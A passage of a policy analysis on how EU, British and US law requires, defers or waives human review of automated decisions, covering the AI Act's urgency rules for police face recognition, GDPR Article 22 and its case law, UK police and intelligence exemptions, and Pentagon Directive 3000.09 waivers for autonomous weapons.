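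In urgent cases involving exceptional reasons of public security or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, police and civil-protection authorities may put a system into service before they have the waiver. They must then request it "during or after the use without undue delay", as Statewatch's *Automating Authority* quotes the provision, which sets no limit in hours. If the regulator refuses, they must stop using the system immediately and discard all results and outputs.

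Other member states and the Commission have 15 days to object to an authorisation, and if nobody does, it counts as justified. If there is an objection, the Commission consults the country concerned and decides whether the authorisation is justified. If it is not, the regulator must withdraw it. Statewatch points out that people affected by the system have no right to object in this procedure.

Systems used under Article 46 must still meet the oversight requirements. The regulator may authorise a system only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's high-risk requirements, so the means to override and stop it should already be there. But police may start using the system before anyone has verified this.

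How much protection is lost depends on the system. Providers of most police software do the conformity assessment themselves, so Article 46 postpones only an internal check. Providers of face recognition must sometimes use an outside assessor, for instance when no technical standards exist for them to follow, and in those cases an urgent deployment can postpone an external check.

### One urgent search

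Suppose a man abducts a girl on a Friday evening in January 2028, and police cannot reach a judge in time. National law permits live face-recognition searches for abducted people and has dropped the two-person check. The police have completed their impact assessment, but the supplier of their new system has not finished the conformity assessment.

| Time | What happens | Where a person must act |
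|---|---|---|
| Friday 18:00 | Police decide that the case is urgent and limit the search to certain stations | Before the machine: a police officer decides |
| 18:10 | The system starts comparing passers-by with the girl's photograph | During the machine's work: a trained person oversees it but need not approve each comparison |
| 18:50 | The system reports a match; officers find the girl, but the man escapes | No second person has to confirm the match |
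| 21:00 | Police use station recordings to find out who the man is | No judge has to authorise this first identification |
| Saturday 09:00 | Police know his name and search other recordings for him | After the machine: police must request authorisation by Monday 09:00 |
| Saturday 11:00 | Police arrest the man | After the match but before the arrest: an officer must rely on more than the system's output |
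| Saturday 18:10 | The 24 hours for the live search run out | After the machine: police must have asked the judge by now |
| Without undue delay, but at no fixed hour | Police report the unassessed system | After the machine: police ask the data-protection authority to authorise it |
| No deadline in these articles | The judge and the data-protection authority decide | After the machine: a refusal requires police to stop and delete |

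In urgent cases, only the police have to act before the system is used. The judge and the data-protection authority, who are supposed to restrain the police, become involved later. The arrest is the main safeguard, because the system cannot carry it out and the law requires a human judgment immediately before it. Deferred review is therefore less dangerous here than it would be for a system that acts on its own output.

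However, a refusal has limited force because the live search is over by the time the judge reads the request. Police must delete the data, but that does not compensate a passer-by whom officers questioned because of a false match. National criminal procedure probably determines whether a court would exclude evidence from the search. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, quoted in Biometric Update, argues that oversight mostly starts after the violation and so does not protect people beforehand. That is a fair criticism of this timetable, although waiting for a judge would have put the girl at risk.

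The judge will also know how the search ended. A judge needs some independence to rule that police should not have started a search that found a missing child, and a search that found nobody may look less necessary than it did when it began.

### The postponement of the high-risk duties

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, postponed the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses, which include biometrics, policing and border control. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The postponement covers all of Articles 14 and 26. Until those dates, the Act does not require providers to design for human oversight, users to appoint trained overseers, or two people to confirm a biometric match. It also does not require police to request authorisation to search recorded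 footage, though data-protection law and national law may.

The postponement did not change Article 5's start date, so the limits on live searches and the 24-hour exception already apply. It also did not cover Article 46, since that article is in a different part of the Act. Article 46 has little effect for now, because it offers temporary relief from requirements that have not started to apply.

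Some systems have more time to comply. If a provider puts a model on the market before the duties start, its grace period also covers later units of the same unchanged design. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force could buy a face-recognition system in 2029 that does not meet Article 14 if the supplier had sold the same model in 2027. The EU's large border and police databases have until 31 December 2030 to comply if they enter use before 2 August 2027.

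The Omnibus gives administrative reasons for the new dates. Technical standards and guidance were late, member states had been slow to set up their regulators, and keeping the old date risked a significant increase in costs. The recital on the postponement does not mention competitiveness, which appears elsewhere in the preamble as a reason for developing joint standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and other product laws.

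The postponement is therefore weak evidence that competition undermines human-involvement rules. It delayed the duties for all providers of these systems at once, and foreign companies that sell in the EU would have had to meet them too. Lawmakers may have worried about foreign rivals without saying so in that recital, but the late standards are enough to explain the delay.

Police lobbying probably explains more about the exceptions for law enforcement. Statewatch obtained a document in which the European Clearing Board, an informal group of senior police officers, took credit for "important changes in the Council position", including changes on remote biometrics and exceptions for law enforcement. Lobbyists tend to overstate their influence, but the document suggests that even without a foreign rival, a law can lose human checks because the people it would restrain have good access to its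 drafters.

We found no figures on how often police have used any of the urgency procedures. There are not yet many cases to count involving recorded footage or unassessed systems. National authorities must send the Commission annual reports on authorisations and refusals of live searches, and the Commission must publish a yearly report that leaves out sensitive operational data. If those reports separate urgent requests from ordinary ones, they will show how often judges refuse a search that has already begun.

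## Automated decisions and national security in data-protection law

Most of the AI Act's duties do not apply yet, but data-protection law already gives rights to people affected by a decision. These rights have their own security exceptions, which differ between the EU and Britain.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The protection Article 22 of the GDPR gives depends on what permits the automated decision. If the decision is based on consent or a contract, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, Article 22 requires only that the law include "suitable measures" to protect the person. A recital mentions human intervention in this case, but Article 22 does not. Public authorities mostly rely on such laws, so the right to a human reviewer is least certain when the state makes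 the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice largely ruled out avoiding Article 22 by splitting the work so that one company's computer produces a score and another company's employee acts on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, and it gave her only general information. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the article would not cover the agency, which could explain the score, and the lender would be responsible for a score it could not explain.

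The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects.

The judgment does not define how heavily someone must rely on a score for the score itself to count as an automated decision. It probably does not count if a loan officer weighs it against income and savings, but it probably does if the officer rejects everyone below a threshold. The same reasoning could apply to security work. If border guards stop nearly everyone whom a computer flags, the office that produced the flags has arguably made the decision. But the case was about credit, and a court might reach a different conclusion about a flag that only prompts a closer look.

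### Security exceptions in EU law

Under Article 2, the GDPR does not apply to activities outside EU law, to member states' work under the common foreign and security policy, or to police and other authorities when they deal with crime and threats to public security. The Court reads the exclusion for activities outside EU law narrowly, in line with its wider case law on national security. It covers state authorities that protect national security, but an airline that collects passengers' data remains under the GDPR even if an intelligence service wants the data.

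Where the GDPR does apply, Article 23 lets the EU or a member state pass a law that restricts people's rights, including those in Article 22, to protect national security, defence, public security or several other interests. The restriction must be necessary and proportionate and leave the essence of fundamental rights intact. Where relevant, the law must also specify which data it covers and how it prevents abuse. An official cannot skip a required human check by relying on Article 23 alone, because a legislature must first have passed a law that allows it.

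Police work falls under a separate 2016 directive, which each member state turns into national law. Article 11 of the directive prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises such decisions. Consent and contracts are not grounds for an exception. The authorising law must provide at least a right to human intervention, which makes the directive stricter than the GDPR on this point.

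The right is harder to use against the police because they may withhold information that would harm an investigation. The person can then ask the data-protection regulator to check on their behalf, but the regulator may tell them little more than that it has checked. The directive also excludes activities outside EU law, so neither Article 22 nor Article 11 guarantees a human reviewer when an EU country's intelligence service makes the decision.

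### Human review of passenger records

The Court dealt with human review in a security setting in *Ligue des droits humains* (June 2022), a case brought by a Belgian human-rights group. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send booking data to a national passenger information unit. The unit's computers compare the data with police databases and preset criteria, such as travel patterns typical of smugglers. The directive requires a person to review every match individually, and forbids authorities from basing a decision that seriously affects someone solely on the automated processing.

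The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. It noted that in 2018 and 2019 human reviewers had found at least five out of six matches to be wrong. Without that review, police would have received those wrong matches too.

The judgment requires the reviewer to use clear, objective criteria to check whether the match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the computer's result is discriminatory, so simply approving the computer's list is not enough. The unit may pass the match on only if the review produces a reasonable suspicion. It must also document the review so that others can later check whether it was lawful. If the reviewer and the computer disagree, the authorities that receive the result must give preference to the reviewer's conclusion.

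The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their criteria without human intervention, because the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. It added that if a system is opaque, it might be impossible to know why a passenger matched, which would hamper both the reviewer and a passenger who wanted to go to court.

Passengers have no right to see the criteria during the administrative procedure, but they must be able to understand enough about how the criteria work to decide whether to sue. If they sue, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program applied them. The passengers must be able to see them too, unless state security prevents it.

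This is one of the more useful cases for testing whether competition undermines human-involvement rules, because the stakes are high and there is little competition. A missed match could let a terrorist board a plane, but no rival gains by skipping the review, and the same rule binds the other EU countries that apply the directive. Reviewers also usually have time, since airlines send the data 24 to 48 hours before departure and again when the flight closes. The rule's survival suggests that high stakes alone do not undermine a requirement for human review, but it is little evidence of what would happen if reviewers had only seconds.

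### Britain's general and police rules

Britain copied the GDPR into its own law when it left the EU, and the *Data Protection Act 2018* adds separate regimes for the police (Part 3) and the intelligence services (Part 4). Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* changed the rules on automated decisions in all three regimes. Most of it took effect on 5 February 2026.

The law firm Freshfields, in *UK data reforms unpacked*, says the old general rule largely prohibited solely automated decisions. Articles 22A to 22D, which replaced it, permit them on most legal grounds if the organisation provides safeguards. It must inform people about such decisions, let them comment, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. The old restrictions now apply mainly to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

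One provision tightens the rules on human involvement for security purposes, where exceptions usually loosen them. The 2025 Act created a simpler legal ground for organisations other than public authorities to use personal data for certain recognised purposes, including national security, defence and the detection of crime. Article 22B forbids solely automated decisions that have serious effects and rely on this ground, even in part. A company must therefore keep a person meaningfully involved when it uses this ground to screen people for a security threat, but not when it screens loan applicants on an ordinary commercial ground.

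Before the Act, police could not take a significant decision by solely automated means unless a law required or authorised it, as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator, explained in *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*. Under section 50B, this restriction now applies only to decisions that use sensitive data, which police may also automate if the person explicitly consents. Police may automate other decisions, subject to safeguards like those in the general rules.

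Section 50C(3) then allows the police to skip the safeguards on three conditions:

- The exemption must be required for a listed reason, such as national security, public security, the investigation of crime or the rights of others.
- The police must reconsider the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable".
- The reconsideration must have meaningful human involvement.

This is deferred review, but unlike the AI Act's rules on face-recognition searches, section 50C sets no deadline in hours and lets the force review its own decision. It does not specify what the reviewer must check or require the force to tell the person the outcome. *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, by Kennedys, another law firm, advises organisations to watch for guidance and case law on what "reasonably practicable" means.

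The exception is easy to justify for a covert investigation, since telling a suspect about an automated decision could ruin the case. But secrecy is not a reason to delay human review, because an officer could review the decision beforehand without telling the suspect. The listed reasons excuse the police from informing the person and hearing their side, while the delay comes from the new default, which allows a machine to decide first.

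Section 50D also allows a minister to make regulations that classify certain cases as having, or not having, meaningful human involvement, both in the original decision and in its reconsideration. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. According to the official notes to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, the equivalent power in the general rules is meant to provide clarity as technology changes. A government could use the section 50D power to rule out token reviews, or to approve them when it wants to act quickly.

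Section 88 of the 2025 Act created a second, wider exception for the police. It inserted section 78A, which allows them to disregard any of the individual rights in Part 3 where national security requires it. Those rights include the safeguards in section 50C, so in principle police could also avoid the later reconsideration. Section 78A has applied since 5 September 2025, according to Magrath's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*.

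Police should rarely be able to justify using the exemption to skip human review of an automated decision. The ICO's *National security exemption* says the exemption is not a blanket one, and that police should be able to show a link between complying with a specific provision and the need to protect national security. A letter telling a terrorist suspect about a decision could clearly do harm, but it is much harder to see how an officer privately reviewing that decision could.

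### The intelligence services and ministerial certificates

Unlike the EU, Britain gives people rights over automated decisions by its intelligence services (MI5, the Secret Intelligence Service, or SIS, and the communications agency GCHQ). Section 96 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* forbids these services from making fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, unless the person consents, a law requires or authorises the decision, or the decision concerns a contract with that person.

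Where a law authorises the decision, section 97 adds a right to intervene. The service must notify the person as soon as reasonably practicable. The person then has a month to ask it to reconsider or to take a new decision that is not entirely automated, and the service has a month to reply. As written, this duty to notify is stronger than the one the police now have. According to the notes to the 2025 Act, a general notice may be enough to inform people under the general rules, and the police safeguards use the same wording as those rules.

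The 2025 Act weakened the definition behind these rights. An intelligence service's decision now counts as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The police test depends instead on whether human involvement was meaningful. If an intelligence analyst could reject any of a thousand alerts but never opens one, the resulting decisions probably do not count as entirely automated. The definition requires only a human on the loop, who need not be paying attention.

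Since November 2025, a minister has been able to extend this weaker test to work a police body does jointly with an intelligence service, by issuing a designation notice that places the work under Part 4. Under section 82A of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, the minister must consider the notice necessary for national security and consult the Information Commissioner first. A notice lasts up to five years, with a review at least every year, and people directly affected can appeal. The Commissioner must publish a record of the notice.

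Section 110 lets the intelligence services set aside any of the rights in Part 4, including those in sections 96 and 97, if national security requires it. They can decide for themselves whether it does. A cabinet minister or one of the government's senior law officers can also sign a certificate under section 111, which is then "conclusive evidence" that the exemption is required, according to the Act's chapter on *Exemptions* (2018). The certificate may describe the data in general terms and cover future processing. Similar certificates exist for the police under section 79 and for other organisations under section 27.

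The ICO's *National security certificates* lists six certificates, two for each service, which ministers signed in June and July 2024. In each pair, one covers the service and the other covers outside organisations that work with it. The ICO's guide, *Exemptions*, says that a service cannot rely on the exemption where complying would do no harm, even if a certificate covers the data. An outsider would find it hard to check whether a service follows this advice.

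People can challenge a certificate before the Upper Tribunal in two ways. Anyone directly affected by it can argue that the minister had no reasonable grounds for signing. The tribunal applies the principles of judicial review, so it can quash a certificate if the minister's decision was unreasonable, but not merely because it would have decided differently. Someone already in legal proceedings under the Act can instead argue that a generally worded certificate does not cover their data.

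One such challenge succeeded in 2001, under an earlier Data Protection Act, after the MP Norman Baker had asked whether MI5 held data on him. A tribunal quashed the certificate as too wide because it let MI5 refuse to confirm or deny without considering each request individually. The ruling did not give Baker a right to see any file, but it seems to have had a lasting effect on how ministers word certificates. The certificate that the UK government issued in 2024 for organisations working with SIS says that they will examine each request individually, after consulting SIS.

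### One flagged traveller

Suppose a system flags Ana because she paid cash for a one-way ticket, then automatically blocks her boarding pass, and she misses her flight. The system used no sensitive data, and no certificate covers the case. The legal requirements depend on who runs the system.

| Who runs the system | Must a person look, and when? | Can Ana find out? |
|---|---|---|
| EU immigration office, under the GDPR | Before the block, unless a law authorises full automation; that law must then provide suitable safeguards | Normally, unless a law under Article 23 restricts her rights |
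| EU police, under the police directive | Before the block, unless a law authorises full automation; then at least on her request | Perhaps; police may withhold the information, but she can ask the regulator to check |
| EU passenger information unit, using airline bookings | Always, before the unit passes the match on | Perhaps; she can go to court, where the judge can examine the criteria |
| British police | Not before the block; afterwards on her request, or without a request if police rely on section 50C(3) | Normally, but not if police need to keep it secret under section 50C(3) |
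| British intelligence service | Somebody must have the chance to stop the block beforehand, unless a law authorises full automation; then on her request | Probably not, if the service can neither confirm nor deny that it holds her data |

It would be unlawful for the passenger information unit to block Ana's boarding pass automatically, because no one had reviewed the match. The British police could lawfully have blocked it before any review.

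A right to human review on request is of little use to someone who does not know that a machine made the decision. Ana might assume that the airline had made a mistake. In a secret case, section 50C(3) therefore works better than a right to ask, because the police must reconsider the decision even if Ana never complains. But she would still have missed her flight, and nobody would have to tell her why.

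An intelligence service has a duty to notify Ana, but if national security justifies withholding the notice, she will not know that she can ask for a new decision. This lets the service make her right to human review useless without showing that the review itself would do any harm.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, in a bill separate from the one that postponed the AI Act's duties. The change mainly concerned contracts. At present, someone can argue that automation is not "necessary" for a contract if an employee could have made the decision. The Commission's text would have allowed automation even if an employee could decide instead. The change mattered more to banks and insurers than to security agencies, and it would have kept the right to human intervention afterwards.

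EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that the proposed change to Article 22 appeared to have been removed from an early compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *Digital Rulebook* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes the position's changes to the GDPR, including new rules on pseudonymised data and more time to report data breaches, but does not mention Article 22. This is consistent with EDRi's account, although a summary could leave out a minor amendment.

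The Commission presented its package partly as a way to improve competitiveness, so this looks like a small case of a human-involvement rule staying in place despite economic pressure. The pressure was modest, however, since Article 22 already binds all firms that compete in the EU. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, and the Parliament could still bring the change back. Until a new law takes effect, Article 22 applies as the EU adopted it in 2016.

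## Waivers and revisions of human-judgment rules in the United States

The main American rule on human judgment in weapons, Directive 3000.09, is an internal Pentagon order that the department can rewrite by itself, whereas the EU and British rules on automated decisions are in legislation, which usually takes a parliament to change. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the Pentagon directive in 2012, and a successor, Kathleen Hicks, approved the current version in January 2023. The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 but, according to Breaking Defense, imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

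### Three classes of weapon

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons mainly by what the operator decides and less by how advanced the technology is, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

| Class | What the operator does | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects each target or a specific group of targets; the weapon may track them, time the shot and steer itself | Not needed |
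| Operator-supervised autonomous | Activates the weapon and can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage | Needed, except for certain defensive uses against equipment |
| Autonomous without supervision | Decides whether, when and where to activate the weapon | Needed, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on who selects the target. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and let the weapon attack its members. Selecting a model of tank is not enough, because the weapon would then have to find the individual targets.

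The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can become unclear during an attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation its aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones search the area for individual tanks that seem to belong to the formation, they are arguably selecting targets themselves. The directive doesn't settle whether the swarm is still semi-autonomous, and the answer determines whether it needed a senior review.

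A weapon's class also depends on how the military intends to use it. Anduril, an American defence company, makes Altius drones that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. According to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, which Just Security cites, an operator still decides whether to attack each target. A drone that the military uses only this way can count as semi-autonomous even if its software could do more. A field commander may not switch it to a more autonomous mode without the specific approval that the directive requires.

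### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive holds all three classes to the same standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment". In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and rejected a "one-size-fits-all level of human judgment". The right level can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon.

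Human judgment in this sense means deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not controlling it manually. People can make those decisions before the weapon selects a target. For example, a commander might send an autonomous weapon to a stretch of sea for one hour to attack warships of a certain type. The commander has judged that the area, time and weapon are suitable, although nobody approves the individual attacks. The directive therefore does not require even a human on the loop for every weapon.

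Once activated, the weapon must also complete its attacks within a period and an area that fit the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or request operator input. Its controls must give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment.

There is a good argument for this flexibility. A ship facing twenty incoming missiles could be sunk if someone had to approve each interception, while a planned strike on a building may leave hours for review. The drawback is that the directive sets no minimum level of human judgment for either case, so what it requires in practice depends on the officials who apply it. An outsider would struggle to show that a weapon did not comply with the rule, which is essentially what Harvard's human-rights clinic complained about.

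The Pentagon sometimes describes the rule as stricter than it is. In June 2026, a defence official claimed that under the directive an operator has "always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That may be true of American forces in practice, but the directive does not require it. The directive sets out how a weapon that selects its own targets can gain approval, and the Congressional Research Service confirms that American policy does not prohibit such weapons.

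### The senior review and its waiver

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military puts it into service. The under secretary for research must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve it before it enters service.

At the first review, reviewers check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended area and time, and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. They also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review. At the second review, they check that tests and training have demonstrated these things and that the developer has shown it can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A substantial change to the algorithms, missions,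 targets or operating environment requires a new review.

Some defensive weapons can skip the senior officials' review. They must have a human supervisor, attack only equipment, and either protect crewed sites and vehicles from sudden or massed attacks or defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The directive therefore relaxes its checks where a delay of seconds could do the most harm, but it keeps the operator who can stop the weapon. The Department of Defense also requires its acquisition rules to provide for a record of each decision to skip the review, which makes this exemption easier to audit than a scope exclusion.

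The waiver for "urgent military need", a phrase the directive does not define, can exempt any weapon from review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense decides whether to grant it. Any of the four officials who take part in the two reviews may request a waiver, including one who thinks the process is too slow.

Suppose the Navy wants to send a new autonomous attack boat to a conflict within weeks. A waiver would remove both sets of senior approvals. The Navy would still have to design the boat for appropriate human judgment, test it realistically and get a legal review, because separate parts of the directive require these steps. But the Navy would largely judge for itself whether the level of human judgment was appropriate. Because that standard is so vague, losing an independent check matters more than it may seem.

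No public record shows how often the Pentagon has used this power. In 2023, a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*). As of July 2026, Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but also of no direct denial that it had. The lack of known waivers could mean that the department has never needed one, that its weapons have stayed outside the review, or that it has kept the waivers secret.

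Congress has gradually required more information about the directive. The Congressional Research Service lists three duties, each from an annual defence authorisation act:

- The act for 2024, in section 251, requires the secretary of defense to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it.
- The act for 2025, in section 1066, requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
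- The act for 2026, in section 1061, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver issued under the directive.

The notice requirement in section 1061 closes an important gap, since a waiver could previously stay entirely within the department. A committee that receives a notice can question officials, and Congress can restrict funding. However, the department gives notice after it has issued a waiver, so the requirement does not give Congress a veto. The public may never see the notices, and people outside government would still struggle to check whether "urgent" needs coincide with a rival's advances.

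### The targeting doctrine and NSPM-11

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ. The Pentagon's internal oversight was also thinly staffed. The division that helps teach employees about responsible AI was allowed in 2023 to hire ten people. As of February 2026, only three of those posts were filled, and the department was unlikely to fill the rest.

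The Pentagon then approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The doctrine, which is unclassified but unpublished, sets out how American forces choose what to attack. A new chapter on the future of targeting contains the forecast of AI that initiates actions while humans monitor, according to the Bloomberg News article that NDTV carried in June.

The doctrine is more cautious than its most quoted lines about completely autonomous systems suggest. It warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for complying with the law of war. It recognises that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them.

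The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but it did not define a critical decision. The reply doesn't contradict the disputed chapter, which was about the future. It described current practice, in which the department says its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The doctrine cannot by itself authorise an autonomous weapon, because Directive 3000.09 still requires the senior review or a waiver. But commanders and developers learn from the doctrine what to expect, and they may start planning for weapons that are hard to approve under the present rules.

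President Trump signed memorandum NSPM-11 on 5 June. It set a 90-day deadline, 3 September, for updating Directive 3000.09, and requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year after that. The new version must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also be consistent with the memorandum's policies, which include removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

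The order does not specify whether the Pentagon should keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It requires military AI to be controllable, which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A system meets this definition if a person can monitor and correct it, even if no one approves its attacks. A revised directive could therefore meet this requirement without requiring a human in the loop, as the current directive does.

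Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) notes that NSPM-11 also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which the Biden administration had issued in October 2024. The rescission covered the memorandum's "associated guidance" too. Agencies had 90 days to write a new governance policy for AI in national-security systems, so the old policy ended before its replacement was ready. The administration also planned a classified annex.

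The law firm Crowell & Moring predicted in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the new directive could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the civil-liberties group EPIC accused the administration of paying "lip service" to rights. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritise reliable weapons.

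Horowitz has a point, since a commander has little use for a weapon that might attack friendly troops. But reliability does not ensure human judgment, because a weapon can work exactly as designed without anyone having decided that a particular attack was justified. Horowitz himself wanted Congress to protect the human role by law.

An update could also extend the directive, which currently excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. The human-judgment rule would then cover that software even if a separate missile or drone delivers the strike. The proposal is sensible because a person who fires at whatever the software recommends may have less influence over the attack than the directive's categories imply.

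### The Senate's proposed limits

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation act for 2027 on 10 June. The draft would write the Pentagon's human-judgment standard into law and add "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. Unlike the directive, it would spell out some of what that involves. According to Arms Control Today, systems would have to let operators supervise them, intervene, end an attack and take manual control. They would also have to keep records of how they selected targets.

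Despite its familiar wording, the Senate draft would change the rule. An autonomous weapon that nobody can supervise after launch can be approved under the current directive, but it would apparently not meet the draft's design requirements. In effect, weapons would have to be built so that a human can be on the loop. The draft would not require a person to approve each attack, and NOTUS points out that it doesn't define the level of human judgment needed.

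The hardest case is a weapon that loses contact with its operator. The Congressional Research Service notes that lethal autonomous weapons could be useful where an enemy has jammed communications. A supervision requirement could rule out some of those weapons or require them to stop when the link fails. Either would restrain the military where it has the strongest reason to want autonomy, so Congress's handling of this case would test its commitment to human responsibility better than a general endorsement does.

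The draft would also put the Pentagon's existing review process into law, set up a register of failures and near misses, and forbid the use of AI to decide on launching a nuclear weapon. But the committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology. It gave new duties to the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the administration wanted to cut by two-thirds. If the cut goes ahead, the law could require tests that the office lacks the staff to run properly.

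Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, sponsored the provision on human responsibility. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that it would override a looser directive by preventing the removal of people from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The provision would override a directive that abolished human judgment altogether, but a directive that moved the judgment to an earlier stage might still comply if the weapon had the required controls.

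The rules had support from both parties in committee. They largely follow a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted them into the base text. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that lawmakers also had to consider adversaries' new capabilities, because American forces would have to respond to them. The committee evidently thought it could still set a legal minimum for human supervision.

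The rules are not yet law. The committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9, but an attempt to bring it to the Senate floor failed on 14 July. The House passed its own version on 22 July, by 216 votes to 212. As of 17 November, committee staff were negotiating a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Both bills expire if Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027. Democrats will control both chambers from that date, and Reed is in line to chair the committee that wrote the Senate's text, so the proposal could return even if this bill expires.

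### The overdue directive

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new Directive 3000.09 by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The 2023 version is the latest known text, and nobody outside the government can say whether the human-judgment standard will remain. The department may be late, or it may have issued a revision without publishing it. The second is less likely because the 2023 directive was public from the start, though important changes can go unannounced, as happened with the targeting doctrine. The law would require the secretary to tell the defence committees about a revision even if it was not published.

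The Pentagon has been speeding up decisions in other ways. On 28 September, Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone systems. It sets a ten-day target for legal reviews of these weapons and tells the services not to repeat safety reviews unless something has changed, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The department said the memo did not change the rules on using the systems, so it does not relax the human-judgment requirement.

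The memo changes the incentives of the people who review weapons. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The person who wants to stop a system therefore has to justify the decision, whereas an ordinary waiver requires justification from the person who wants to skip a check. Officials may still refuse for good reasons, but a busy one will find it easier to approve. The memo also allows interim approvals when tests suggest a low or manageable risk.

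Two days later, Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, which is to create a new Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. The Army soon announced plans to speed up the introduction of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Some of these systems may stay under close enough operator control to avoid the senior review. If many do need it, the same few officials will have to examine far more weapons, and requesting a waiver will probably become more tempting.

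The project's leaders set further deadlines on 30 November, including one for consulting Congress about the command's powers by the end of the year. If Congress does not pass legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo obtained by Vincent (2026) and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. That sentence concerns control of money and equipment and does not create a new way around the directive. The rule that should govern the project's most autonomous weapons still has no known publication date, even though the project now has a detailed public timetable.

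### Waivers in civilian agencies

Outside national security, the main government-wide rule is M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget. It requires federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to high-impact AI, including testing, monitoring, trained operators and human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular use. The officer must find in writing that the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.

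The first of these grounds has no equivalent in the weapons directive. It covers cases where a human check could make people less safe, for example by delaying an emergency warning. The second is closer to "urgent military need", because it lets the agency's work take priority over the safeguard.

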